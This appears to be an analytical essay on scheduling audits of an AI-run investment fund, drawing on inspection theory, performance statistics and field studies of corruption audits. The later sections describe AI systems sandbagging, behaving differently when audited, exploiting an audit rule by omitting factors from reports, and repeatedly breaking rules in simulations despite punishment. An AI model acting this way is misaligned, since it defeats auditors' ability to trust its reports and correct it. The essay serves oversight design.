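In the theory behind this result, someone can either work or shirk, and loses the job after failing an inspection. The job also ends if there is a breakthrough or a breakdown. An entrepreneur who shirks makes no breakthrough, so the project will still be running when the inspector arrives. Even an inspection some way off is therefore a real threat.

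A risk manager who shirks may cause a breakdown, and lose the job, before the next inspection. Suppose neglect causes one breakdown a year on average. The chance that the job lasts until an inspection two years away is e^(−2), or 14 percent, so that inspection hardly worries the manager. For an inspection one month away, the chance is 92 percent. The threat therefore has to come from inspections that might happen soon, and with a constant hazard rate an inspection could happen at any time.

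Real inspections are imperfect. Neglect may leave evidence only some of the time, and someone who passes an inspection today would probably pass another tomorrow, so auditors have a reason to space their visits out. Fixed dates remain best for breakthroughs, and become best for preventing breakdowns if neglect raises the risk of one only moderately. If neglect raises that risk a lot, the best policy is a period without inspections, then a possible inspection on a set date, then random inspections at a constant rate. The mixed policy in the table above has the same form, although Varas and colleagues arrived at it for a different reason. Random dates also become best if a burst of good work just before an inspection can remove the evidence of earlier neglect.

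A fund manager's job has elements of both. Someone who invests in a few young companies looks for breakthroughs, and many attempts will fail even with hard work. The manager of a very large fund that stays close to an index has less to gain from a brilliant idea and more to lose from a breach of the mandate or a bad valuation. An AI manager of the example fund would probably be closer to the second case, and that is a reason for some random inspections of its limits, data and valuations. A review of its investment strategy could keep to fixed dates.

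The comparison is loose, because a fund does not end after one success or failure. The reasoning applies only if the fund would remove the AI manager after a serious breakdown.

### Why it can help to report late

The best theoretical case for periodic reports comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991), which examines partners who see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct. It compares the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and a shorter delay before the partners learn what has happened. All three would have the same effect if the partners could observe each other perfectly. With imperfect signs, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but when the rate is already low, faster decisions and faster reports make cooperation harder.

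An example with one auditor and one human fund manager shows why. Suppose the manager can gain $1 million in any month by neglecting the mandate. A month's results look bad to the auditor 20 percent of the time if the manager is honest, by chance, and 50 percent of the time if the manager neglects the mandate. If the auditor reports monthly and each bad month brings a penalty, neglect raises the chance of a penalty by 30 percentage points. To deter neglect, the penalty must be at least $1 million ÷ 0.3, or about $3.3 million. An honest manager would still pay it in 20 percent of months, which averages $2 million a quarter.

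Suppose instead that the auditor reports quarterly and the manager pays only if all three months look bad. This happens to an honest manager 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³), and one neglectful month raises the chance to 2 percent (0.5 × 0.2²). The penalty has to be $1 million ÷ (0.02 − 0.008), or about $83 million, but an honest manager pays it so rarely that the average cost falls by two-thirds, to $667,000 a quarter.

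A yearly report can work similarly. With a penalty of about $30 million for five or more bad months out of 12, an honest manager would lose about $2.2 million a year on average, compared with $8 million under monthly reports.

This works only if the auditor keeps the monthly results secret. If the manager learned that January looked good, a penalty for the first quarter would be impossible and nothing would deter neglect in February and March. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter neglect but small enough for the manager to pay, which limits how long the auditor can withhold results.

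This argument supports delaying the reports, but not the checks. An auditor could check the example fund every night and tell its managers the results at the end of the quarter. Waiting would be a poor way to handle a fault costing $200 million a day, but it makes more sense for evidence too weak to act on by itself, such as a month of slightly high trading costs.

Incentives can also survive irregular delays. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that patient players can still cooperate when information about each other's actions arrives after random delays, by waiting to respond until the information has probably arrived. But if the fund will replace a version of an AI manager after three months, there is little time to reward or punish that version.

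### Where the theory may fail for an AI manager

In these models, the inspected party wants something that a bad result can take away, such as income, a bigger budget or a job. A human portfolio manager usually does, but an AI manager's behaviour comes from training and instructions, so the prospect of losing capital or being switched off might not affect its decisions. If so, the only reason left to inspect would be to gather information, and Varas and colleagues' results would favour fixed dates.

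The staff who choose and supervise the AI manager's versions would still respond to incentives because they have careers to protect, and so would its supplier, which could lose its contract. Auditors might therefore check the staff and the supplier on random dates, and the software on planned dates.

Surprise could still be useful for testing the software. In the models, an inspection reveals the truth whenever it takes place, but a real audit of an AI manager might not. Brundage and colleagues recommend that deeper audits of AI companies look for *sandbagging*, in which an AI system performs worse in tests than it could. If an AI manager behaved differently when it detected an audit, auditors would learn more by testing it without warning, ideally with cases it could not distinguish from ordinary work.

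The models also assume that inspections are costly, because otherwise the inspector could inspect all the time. Automated checks can run almost constantly, but investigations and expert reviews cannot.

A penalty must also be credible. The example fund could take capital away from its AI manager, but a bad yearly audit would usually concern versions the fund had already replaced. Threatening to drop the supplier might have more effect, but the supplier would know the threat was empty if the fund could not run without it for a while.

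### Counting transactions instead of days

Auditors can also time their inspections by the amount of activity. *Minimizing Cost of Continuous Audit* (Pathak, Chaouch and Sriram, 2005) compares database audits that start after a set number of events with audits that start after a set time, to find the strategy that costs least to run in the long term. An earlier study by Orman looked for the strategy that let the fewest errors into a database.

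Pathak and colleagues use the mathematics of *regenerative processes*, which repeatedly return to the same starting point. If each audit clears the accumulated errors, the long-run average cost is the expected cost of one cycle, from one audit to the next, divided by the cycle's expected length.

A simple version works for the example fund. Suppose a review costs *C*, *f* faults occur each day, and each fault costs *h* a day until the next review finds it. If *D* days pass between reviews, the average fault waits *D*/2 days, so the average daily cost is:

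*C*/*D* + *fhD*/2

The total daily cost is lowest when *D* = √(2*C*/*fh*). If a review costs $90,000, the fund has two faults a day and each costs $10,000 a day, the best interval is three days, or 600,000 transactions. The total cost is then $60,000 a day, compared with $100,000 for daily reviews and $75,000 for one every six days. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of a review, so if automation cut that cost 100-fold, to $900, the interval would shorten tenfold, to 0.3 days.

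With steady trading, it makes no difference whether the auditors count days or transactions. But suppose the fund makes 100,000 transactions a day in quiet periods and 400,000 in busy ones, and faults rise and fall in proportion. Reviews after every 600,000 transactions would come every six days in quiet periods and every day and a half in busy ones.

Whether this saves money depends on how faults do harm. Some do more harm the longer they last, such as a missing payment that earns no interest. Others do harm each time the fund uses them, such as a wrong share count that affects every order for that company. The table uses an assumed cost of five cents per later transaction for the second kind, or $10,000 on a normal day.

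| Average daily cost | Review every 3 days | Review every 600,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm grows with time, quiet period | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Harm grows with time, busy period | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Harm grows with use, quiet period | $37,500 | $30,000 |
| Harm grows with use, busy period | $150,000 | $120,000 |

Counting transactions saves 20 percent when harm grows with use, but nothing when harm grows with time. Counting would probably work well for faults in an AI manager's data or code, which can spread through thousands of orders on a busy day.

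A simple count has other weaknesses. It gives a $1 billion purchase the same weight as a $100 fee, so auditors might count dollars as well as transactions. An AI manager could also delay a review, intentionally or not, by combining several orders into one. If the fund's staff could see the count, they would know when the next review was coming, just as they would with a fixed date. The auditors could reduce these problems by varying the threshold at random and setting a maximum time between reviews.

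### Schedules proposed for AI companies

Recent proposals for auditing AI companies combine fixed dates, triggers and constant checks. Brundage and colleagues want things that change faster to be checked more often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice to internal auditors at companies that build the most capable models.

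| What the auditor examines | Brundage and colleagues | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who may approve a release | Once or twice a year | Once a year |
| New releases and incidents | A review after each event | A rapid review, within six to eight weeks, if the event is serious |
| The model's abilities and safeguards | Reviews after training or release, with automated checks on behaviour | Two to four times a year if the risk justifies it |
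| Settings, logs and access controls | Constant automated checks | Yearly audits for stable controls, constant checks for fast-changing ones |

Gomez and colleagues also separate how often auditors revise their plan from how often they audit each subject. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and advises reviewing it every quarter. Without the quarterly review, a yearly plan could miss a large change. If the example fund's AI manager started trading derivatives in March, auditors following their January plan might spend the rest of the year on property.

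Reviews triggered by a new release can still finish late. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major AI model releases, so a six-to-eight-week review that began on release day would take 38 to 51 percent of the time until the next release. In the example fund, which changes versions every three months, the review would last for roughly half of a version's time in charge. The fund might let a new version manage only a small share of its money until the review ended.

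Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change to an AI system must be to need a new review. They add that the schedule should depend on both how much harm a change could do and how often such changes happen. A rarely used power to move a tenth of the fund overnight could deserve more attention than a setting that changes every day.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs about $300,000 to $600,000. The next takes several months and costs $1 million or more. The top two levels need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

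These estimates are for AI companies, and a fund's audit could cost more or less. But even $5 million a year would be 0.00025 percent of the example fund's value, and a fault costing $200 million a day would cost $5 million in a fortieth of a trading day. A shortage of qualified auditors would probably limit the fund more than the price would.

Gomez and colleagues describe the burdens of auditing but don't estimate them in money. They report that companies rarely audit the same area two to four times a year, because each audit takes weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting. The audited staff have to give interviews and find documents when they could be working on safety. Continuous auditing burdens them less, but it needs a large initial investment, engineers to maintain it and skills that many internal auditors lack. The audit software also needs checking, and the software that checks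 it might need checking too.

Brundage and colleagues propose unannounced inspections only at their highest level, and Gomez and colleagues do not list random dates among their options. A fund could use random dates at lower levels too. Its auditors could keep their yearly review and constant checks, and also pick one day each quarter at random to test the AI manager and watch how its supervisors work.

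## Why faster auditing does not speed up the verdict on performance

An AI manager could pass every constant check and surprise inspection and still be a poor investor. Suppose the example fund buys a $500 million stake in a shipping company. A program can check within seconds whether the mandate allows the purchase, and a control in the order system can block it if it doesn't. But nobody can tell that quickly whether it was a good investment. Even if the shares rise or fall 10 percent in a month, the change may reflect luck rather than the quality of the decision.

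A performance auditor needs a long record of results to separate skill from luck, and checking those results more often does not lengthen the record.

### Why more frequent observation does not help

*On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) showed that observing returns more often improves the estimate of how much they vary, but not the estimate of their average. The paper is about the stock market as a whole, but the mathematics also applies to the difference between a fund's return and its benchmark's.

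Suppose a fund grows from 100 to 104 in a year. An auditor who also knows that it stood at 90 in June can split the year in two, but the June figure cancels out:

(90 ÷ 100) × (104 ÷ 90) = 104 ÷ 100

With 250 daily figures, average growth still depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them. The June figure matters for risk, however, because a fund that fell to 90 on the way varied more than one that rose steadily.

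In the general case, suppose the return averages *μ* a year with a standard deviation of *σ*, and returns in different periods are independent. Merton uses logarithmic returns, which add up over time. An auditor divides *T* years into *n* equal periods.

1. The return in each period has an average of *μT*/*n* and a variance of *σ*²*T*/*n*.
2. The sum of all *n* returns has an average of *μT* and a variance of *σ*²*T*.
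3. Dividing the sum by *T* gives the estimated yearly average, which has a variance of *σ*²/*T* and so a standard error of *σ*/√*T*.

The number of observations, *n*, cancels out. By contrast, the standard error of the estimated variance is about *σ*²√(2/*n*), which shrinks as *n* grows. Merton calculates that with 52 years of data, this error would be about 19 times larger with yearly figures than with daily ones.

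He put the standard deviation of the US stock market's yearly return at 20.4 percent for the 52 years to June 1978. The standard error of the average return over that period is therefore 20.4/√52, or 2.8 percentage points, and recording prices every hour would not reduce it.

The example fund's return differs from its benchmark by much less than that. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points a year, as in Norway's fund, an auditor with one quarter of daily data could estimate that standard deviation to within about 0.03 points. With three monthly returns, the error would be about 0.15 points. Daily data would help the auditor confirm that the fund was well inside a risk limit of 1.25 points. But with either set of data, the standard error of the fund's average return above its benchmark would be 0.74 points a year, or about $15 billion on a $2 trillion fund.

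Old prices limit how far frequent observation can improve even the estimate of risk. Some shares may last trade an hour before the market closes, so a daily index misses part of the day's movement. Merton's correction implies that raw daily data from 1962 to 1978 captured only about 59 percent of the market's true variance. The problem is presumably worse for a fund's unlisted buildings, which valuers may price only a few times a year.

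### How many years it takes

The *information ratio* is a manager's average yearly return above the benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that yearly difference. A manager who beats the benchmark by 0.185 points a year, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, has a ratio of 0.5.

To judge whether such a result could be luck, statisticians divide the average by its standard error, which gives a *t-value*. Since Merton's standard error is *σ*/√*T*:

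*t* = average ÷ (*σ*/√*T*) = information ratio × √years

A manager with no skill would reach a t-value of 2 by luck about 2 percent of the time, so many analysts treat 2 as reasonable evidence of skill. Reaching that value takes (2 ÷ information ratio)² years. The table applies this formula to the example fund, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points and a new version of the AI manager every three months.

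| Information ratio | Gain above benchmark a year | Time to a t-value of 2 | Versions used in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $2.2 billion | 44 years | 178 |
| 0.5 | $3.7 billion | 16 years | 64 |
| 1.0 | $7.4 billion | 4 years | 16 |
| 3.0 | $22 billion | 5 months | about 2 |

These times are optimistic. A manager whose true ratio is 0.5 can expect a t-value of 2 after 16 years, but half the time bad luck would leave the actual t-value below 2. The manager would need about 32 years to have a four-in-five chance of reaching 2.

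The calculation also assumes that skill stays the same. Merton notes that an average return is even harder to estimate if it changes over time, and a new version of an AI manager might well change it. To reach a t-value of 2 in its three months, a version would need a ratio of 4, or a gain of nearly $30 billion a year. Some versions would also look skilled by chance. If the fund used 64 versions with no skill, it could expect one or two of them to reach a t-value of 2.

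The fault described earlier, which cost the example fund 0.01 percent of its value each day, is equivalent to an information ratio of about −6.8. An auditor can therefore detect a serious, steady loss from returns within weeks, but may need decades of returns to tell a slightly good manager from a slightly bad one.

### Managers who make many bets

A manager who makes thousands of small, independent bets can have a much higher ratio. Suppose each bet wins or loses the same amount and the manager is right 51.5 percent of the time. The average gain is 3 percent of the stake, with a standard deviation of almost exactly the stake itself. With *N* independent bets a year, the average gain grows in proportion to *N* but the standard deviation grows only with √*N*, so:

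information ratio = 0.03 × √*N*

With 100 bets a year the ratio is 0.3, and with 10,000 it is 3.0. The manager is no better at picking winners in the second case, but an auditor could recognise the skill in about five months instead of 44 years. This is consistent with Merton's result, because the auditor sees the outcomes of 10,000 separate bets rather than looking at one bet 10,000 times.

Auditors can also judge parts of the job separately. They can measure trading costs, for example, by comparing the price when the AI manager placed an order with the price the fund paid. Suppose this cost varies between trades with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of the trade's value, and a new version lowers the average by 0.02 percent. If the fund divided its 1,900 daily trades between the old and new versions at random, the difference would reach a t-value of 2 in just over five trading days. Both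 versions would trade in the same markets on the same days, so better market conditions could not explain the saving, whereas they may partly explain the one in Norway.

An auditor can also quickly assess forecasts that soon prove right or wrong. If an AI manager made 500 predictions about changes in the index, each with 80 percent confidence, about 400 should come true. If only 375 did, the shortfall would be 2.8 standard deviations, and the auditor could conclude that the AI manager was overconfident. But a forecast of an office building's rent in ten years takes ten years to check, and a fund can keep its trading costs low while buying shares it should not have bought.

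A very large fund probably cannot rely on many small bets for its overall result, for two reasons. The first is that a strategy that exploits small price differences has limited capacity. Buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down, so the strategy stops working once too much money follows it. Suppose such a strategy could use $2 billion and earned 10 percent a year above its benchmark. The auditors might confirm its success within months, but it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the example fund's annual return, and the auditors would learn nothing from it about the other 99.9 percent of the money.

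The other reason is that bets are rarely independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* bets are worth only this many independent ones:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 bets are equivalent to 99 independent ones. The ratio falls from 3.0 to 0.3, and the time to reach a t-value of 2 rises from five months to about 45 years. An AI manager's bets could easily be correlated, because a single model might apply the same mistaken view of interest rates to thousands of companies. A fund with many human portfolio managers has some protection against this because the managers are likely to disagree.

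### What frequent evaluation does to long-term investment

If a fund's overseers do not want to wait decades, they can judge the manager on short-term results anyway. Research on how often companies report to shareholders gives some idea of what might happen.

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short‐Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which frequent reports make share prices respond sooner to bad investments, which discourages managers from making them. But frequent reports also make managers more likely to choose projects that pay early over projects that are worth more in the long run. For example, a factory that loses money for two years and then earns a great deal would first produce eight poor quarterly reports. *Haresh Sapra on the dangers of forcing companies to report financial information*, an account of the research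 from the University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, describes a feedback loop in which investors who see more reports expect more good results, and executives try to provide them.

The effect of more frequent reporting can be tested on US companies, which moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) used a *difference-in-differences* method, which compares the change in investment at companies that began reporting more often with the change at companies that did not. It found that more frequent reporting came with a large decline in investment. Further analysis suggested that short-sighted management was a more likely explanation than companies dropping wasteful projects.

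Later evidence is less clear. Robert Pozen of MIT studied Britain, where 515 companies began quarterly reporting in 2007, and his results challenge the idea that quarterly reporting causes short-termism, according to Institutional Investor's *quarterly reports are not the problem research finds*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, reviews this and other research in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The SEC notes that British quarterly statements required much less detail than American ones, and many contained no sales or earnings figures. The British result is therefore weak evidence about frequent reports of actual profits. The review also cites Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues, who found that EU companies required to report quarterly were more likely to distort their operations, for instance by overproducing or cutting optional spending. By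 contrast, Peter Kajüter and colleagues found that mandatory quarterly reports did not lead to short-sighted investment by companies in Singapore.

*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* describes an experiment, which avoids some of the problems of comparing countries and decades. Frequent reports made participants modestly more short-termist but did not deliver their supposed benefit of reducing overinvestment. Letting participants announce nonbinding investment plans did reduce overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent.

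This research has become part of a political argument. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to their annual report. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chair Atkins (2026) argued that rigid rules had kept companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suited them. He hopes the change will encourage more companies to go public and stay public.

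The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and two groups representing financial advisers warned that the SEC's plan to cut company filings would widen information gaps and raise costs (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). By 8 August, a tracker by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach showed that 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan (MLex, *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*). The SEC had not adopted the rule by late August, but the rule might apply in 2027.

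The SEC doubts that reporting frequency has much effect on investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and thinks executives' pay may matter more. It also says that accountants, who review quarterly statements without fully auditing them, might be slower to find errors and weak controls if they did fewer of these reviews. Frequent checks can therefore improve the accounts even if frequent judgments of performance harm investment.

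### Whether daily scores would affect an AI manager

In companies, the pressure comes through people who care about share prices, bonuses and their jobs. An AI manager may not care about any of these. If auditors calculated its return every day but neither the AI manager nor anyone who controlled it used the figure, the calculation would presumably change nothing.

Choosing versions of the AI manager by score could still create pressure. If the fund kept whichever version had earned the most in the past quarter, it would tend to keep versions that did well over a quarter, whether or not any had been trying to. Training on audit results could have a similar effect, as could staff rewording the AI manager's instructions after a bad month to protect their careers.

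Choosing versions this way would mostly reward luck. Suppose the example fund gives two versions equal amounts of money for three months. One has an information ratio of 0.5 and the other has no skill. If their results are independent, the version with no skill will outperform the other 43 percent of the time, and 36 percent of the time over a full year.

Selecting versions on quarterly results would also favour strategies with large but rare losses that are easy to miss. Suppose one version sells other investors insurance against a market crash. It earns $100 million in 99 months out of 100 and loses $15 billion in the other, for an average loss of $51 million a month. Yet it makes a profit in 97 percent of quarters, so it would probably survive several rounds of selection. The t-value would be misleading because a short record would probably contain no crash, making the returns look high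 and safe. An auditor who read the insurance contracts could find the danger in the first week.

The AI manager might also respond directly to its own daily score if the fund gave it that score as an input. To test whether it would then avoid investments that start slowly, the auditors could give the same version the same investment cases, first with good recent scores and then with bad ones, and see whether its choices changed.

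### What an audit can examine each quarter, each year and each decade

A performance audit of an AI-run fund could therefore examine different things at different intervals:

| Interval | What auditors could examine |
|---|---|
| Every quarter | Trading costs, short-term forecasts, the fund's actual level of risk, and its exposure to rare but very large losses |
| Every year | How the fund chose, tested and replaced versions, how its costs compare with those of similar funds, and whether the reasons for its largest investments still hold |
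| Every decade | Whether the fund beat its benchmark after costs by more than luck would explain, and whether long-term choices such as buying property paid off |

The yearly review would depend on what the AI manager wrote down when it made each decision. If it bought an office building because it expected rents to rise 3 percent a year, the auditors could compare that forecast with actual rents after one year, long before the fund sold the building. A single year of weak rents would not prove the purchase wrong, but the auditors could ask why the AI manager still expected 3 percent. The experiment on announced plans gives tentative support for asking managers to state their intentions and then giving them time to follow through.

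Even a decade may be too short to judge returns confidently. An information ratio of 0.5 gives an expected t-value of only 1.6 after ten years. By then the example fund would have used 40 versions of its AI manager, so the auditors would mainly be judging how well the fund chose and supervised those versions. They would need records of every version, its instructions and the alternatives the fund rejected, which the fund would have to keep from the first year.

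## Whether a late report can change what a manager does

An audit report can affect later decisions, though it cannot undo the ones it covers. Suppose a yearly report finds that the example fund's AI manager let unlisted real estate reach 9 percent of the fund, when the mandate allows 7 percent. The fund could correct whatever caused the breach, such as an unclear instruction, remove the manager, or recover money from whoever was responsible. The ministry that wrote the mandate could tighten it, for instance by requiring approval for each new building.

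A fifth effect, deterrence, occurs before the report exists, because a manager who expects auditors to find a breach may stay within the limit. All five effects can work on a human manager, but an AI manager might not respond to some of them, and the version that caused the breach would often no longer be in use when the report came out.

### How the threat of an audit affects people

Some of the best evidence on deterrence comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), which reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. A village normally had a 4 percent chance of being checked by the government's audit agency. After the villages had won the grant but before they started building, Olken picked 283 of them by lottery and told them that the agency would certainly audit them. The auditors would read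 out their findings at a public village meeting.

Olken measured the missing money by sending engineers to dig ten holes in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. His team also surveyed local prices and wages, and built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost in honest construction. About 28 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with about 19 percent in villages that expected an audit. Across several analyses, the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

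The engineers finished their work before the final audits began. During construction, auditors had visited one village in each subdistrict to show that the threat was real, but those villages did no better than those still waiting for an audit. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have made the difference, rather than anything the auditors corrected, so a late report can deter people if they are sure it will come.

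Almost 20 percent of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which could not prove theft. The threat of an audit worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6 percent.

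Officials also adapted to what the auditors checked by giving more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Even without the extra audits, they had overstated the quantity of materials and labour rather than the price, probably because prices are easier to verify. If an AI manager adapted in the same way, its breaches would move to the areas its auditors checked least.

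Brazil offers evidence on a much larger scale. Since 2003, a federal agency has used public lotteries to choose municipalities for audits of the federal money they receive. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two examining projects from the previous three to four years, so some of the decisions are older than those in most yearly audits. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. Corruption was 8 percent lower in the previously audited municipalities, and a past audit made later legal action 20 percent more likely.

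The average chance of an audit was only about 1.3 percent per lottery, and a past audit did not raise it. But mayors could not know how many lotteries would follow, so an audit may have made another seem more likely. In a 2017 draft, Avis and colleagues reported that corruption also fell by 7.5 percent when a neighbouring municipality had an audit, if local media could spread the news.

The same draft attributes 72 percent of the fall in corruption to fear of legal penalties. In an earlier draft, Avis and colleagues attributed 94 percent to penalties other than losing an election. The share depends on the statistical model, but both drafts suggest that mayors worried more about prosecutors than about voters.

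Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the agency told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of local purchasing with signs of waste or corruption by about 20 percent.

However, the main Brazilian study found no effect on mismanagement. Olken likewise found no improvement in aspects of road quality that depend on skill and cost little, such as how firmly the builders packed the surface. Fear of an audit may reduce theft without making anyone more competent. An AI manager has no obvious use for stolen money, so its faults would more often be errors or misreadings of the mandate. Even if it could fear an audit, that fear might not prevent many of these faults.

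### When the report comes out

A report has more effect if it arrives before someone has to decide whether to keep the manager. In Brazil, Ferraz and Finan (2006) compared mayors whose audit results came out before an election with mayors audited afterwards. Each additional violation in a report cut a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 percent.

Puerto Rico's public auditor examines the island's 78 municipalities in an order set in the 1950s, so mayors have little influence over whether a report comes out before or after an election. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose reports came out before an election. But the improvement had disappeared by the next audit, even though their mayors won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose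 "responsive but corruptible" politicians, who behave well when a report is due before an election but not necessarily afterwards.

Brazil's audits had a more lasting effect, perhaps because mayors could not predict them. This would fit the theory that random inspections motivate people better, but the two programmes also differ in other ways.

The behaviour of other politicians may matter too. Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023) modelled politicians who respond to audits, elections and what their peers regard as acceptable. In the model, audits and elections directly reduce corruption, but their interaction with peer norms can have unintended effects.

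For an AI-run fund, the equivalent of an election might be the renewal of the supplier's contract. If the fund renewed the contract every January and the audit report came out in April, the supplier would have up to nine months to repair its reputation. Publishing the report in December would have more effect, even if its evidence were equally old.

A supplier could also learn to behave like Puerto Rico's mayors. If the fund chose versions by their audit results, it might favor those that did well in audits but less well elsewhere.

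### Continuous auditing as a deterrent

Experiments give only limited support for the idea that continuous auditing deters people more than an annual audit does. George Gonzalez ran two experiments in which participants could repeatedly gain by committing fraud. *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?* (Gonzalez, 2012) compared continuous with periodic auditing at different chances of detection. When detection was likely, continuous auditing did more than periodic auditing to reduce participants' sense that they had an opportunity for fraud, but when detection was unlikely, it did less.

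One possible reason is that people learn from getting away with fraud. Suppose a continuous system catches 5 percent of small frauds. Someone who commits ten of them has a 60 percent chance of never being caught, and would see soon after each one that nothing had happened. Under a yearly audit with the same chance of detection, that person would have to worry until the end of the year. If the continuous system caught half of all frauds, the chance of escaping ten times would be only 0.1 percent, and the person would probably soon learn that fraud gets caught.

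The participants' actual fraud did not change with the type of audit. Gonzalez suspects that his neutral instructions, which avoided words such as "fraud" and "dishonesty", made cheating too easy to justify. He also found some evidence that people felt more uncomfortable hearing audit findings face to face than getting them from a computer. Gonzalez and Hoffman (2018) later published a version of this research as *Continuous auditing's effectiveness as a fraud deterrent*.

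In *The Effects of Continuous Auditing and COVID-19 on Employees’ Likelihood of Complying*, Eulerich, López Kasper and Sofla (2024) asked 125 sales professionals how large a discount they would give a customer. Anything above 50 percent broke company policy. Continuous auditing had no significant overall effect. In a business crisis, it seemed to make less conscientious people more likely to break the policy and more conscientious people less likely to break it.

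Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler reported in 2008 that continuous monitoring can discourage managers from manipulating short-term results, but can also make them less willing to continue a worthwhile long-term project, much as frequent financial reporting may.

These experiments are small and artificial, but they suggest that a fund should not expect its staff to behave better just because software constantly checks their work. The software would also have to be good at finding what they might do wrong.

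### How AI agents respond to the chance of being caught

An audit can deter an agent only if the agent expects it, cares about its result and still exists when the report arrives. An AI manager could expect an audit if its instructions mentioned one. It is harder to know whether it would care about the result, and findings from recent experiments vary by model and penalty.

AI models can respond strongly to consequences when researchers spell them out. In an experiment in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models chose between truthful and misleading reports of the factors behind an answer. Under one rule, the chance of an audit depended on what the model reported, and leaving factors out had the higher expected payoff. Under the other, the chance was the same for every report, and telling the truth had the higher expected payoff. When the models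 could see the expected payoff of each report, they nearly always chose the report with the highest one. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

An AI manager might therefore ignore an audit policy if it had to work out the consequences, and exploit a policy that clearly rewarded omissions. The fund's auditors could reduce the risk of exploitation by auditing some cases regardless of what the AI manager reported. In a simulation of 600 cases from the same work, giving every case at least a 10 percent chance of audit made truthfulness the best choice 98 percent of the time.

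Models also differ in how they treat rules. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), some treated a rule as binding however it was enforced, while others weighed enforcement against costs and deadlines. Every model broke rules in at least one realistic situation. Naming a penalty could turn it into a fee for breaking the rule, as happened at Israeli day-care centres where more parents arrived late after the centres introduced a fine. A mandate that stated a fine for each breach might have the same effect on some AI managers.

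More severe penalties can deter crime, at least in simple simulations. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulated legal society cited in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), harsher expected punishment lowered crime in one-off decisions.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested punishment after the fact in a simulated town of ten AI agents, all using the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also steal from, punch or intimidate each other and set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report these crimes from anywhere in town, and the software punished an offender as soon as it had proof.

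The researchers ran five pairs of two-day simulations. In one simulation of each pair, the chance of proving a true report came from Australian crime statistics, and 42 percent of reports led to proof. In the other, the software could look up every action in a signed record, and 92 percent of reports led to proof. The simulations with the signed record had 118 crimes, compared with 154 in those without it, and had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs.

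However, one agent, Anchor, committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments, which seemed to make no difference to it. The median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The improvement came from the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11.

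Better proof may not have deterred even these nine. Their instructions also told them that a reported crime was "always proven", which may have been enough to deter them. Crime also still gained an agent influence on average. Intimidating another agent earned 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report at least 38 percent of crimes to make intimidation a losing choice.

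The study used one model and one dominant offender, and two of its three authors designed the record system it tested. Still, a fund could face a similar problem if its AI manager's instructions stressed high returns above everything else. An audit finding about a breached limit might then affect the manager as little as punishment affected Anchor.

Telling agents about an auditor may encourage them to report problems as well as deter misconduct. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), researchers told AI agents that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat. The agents then posted twice as often about their own tasks, mostly to point out a test that contradicted their instructions. They also cheated slightly less, but this result was exploratory. The agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to. An AI manager might also tell its auditors about an unclear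 limit if it had an easy way to do so.

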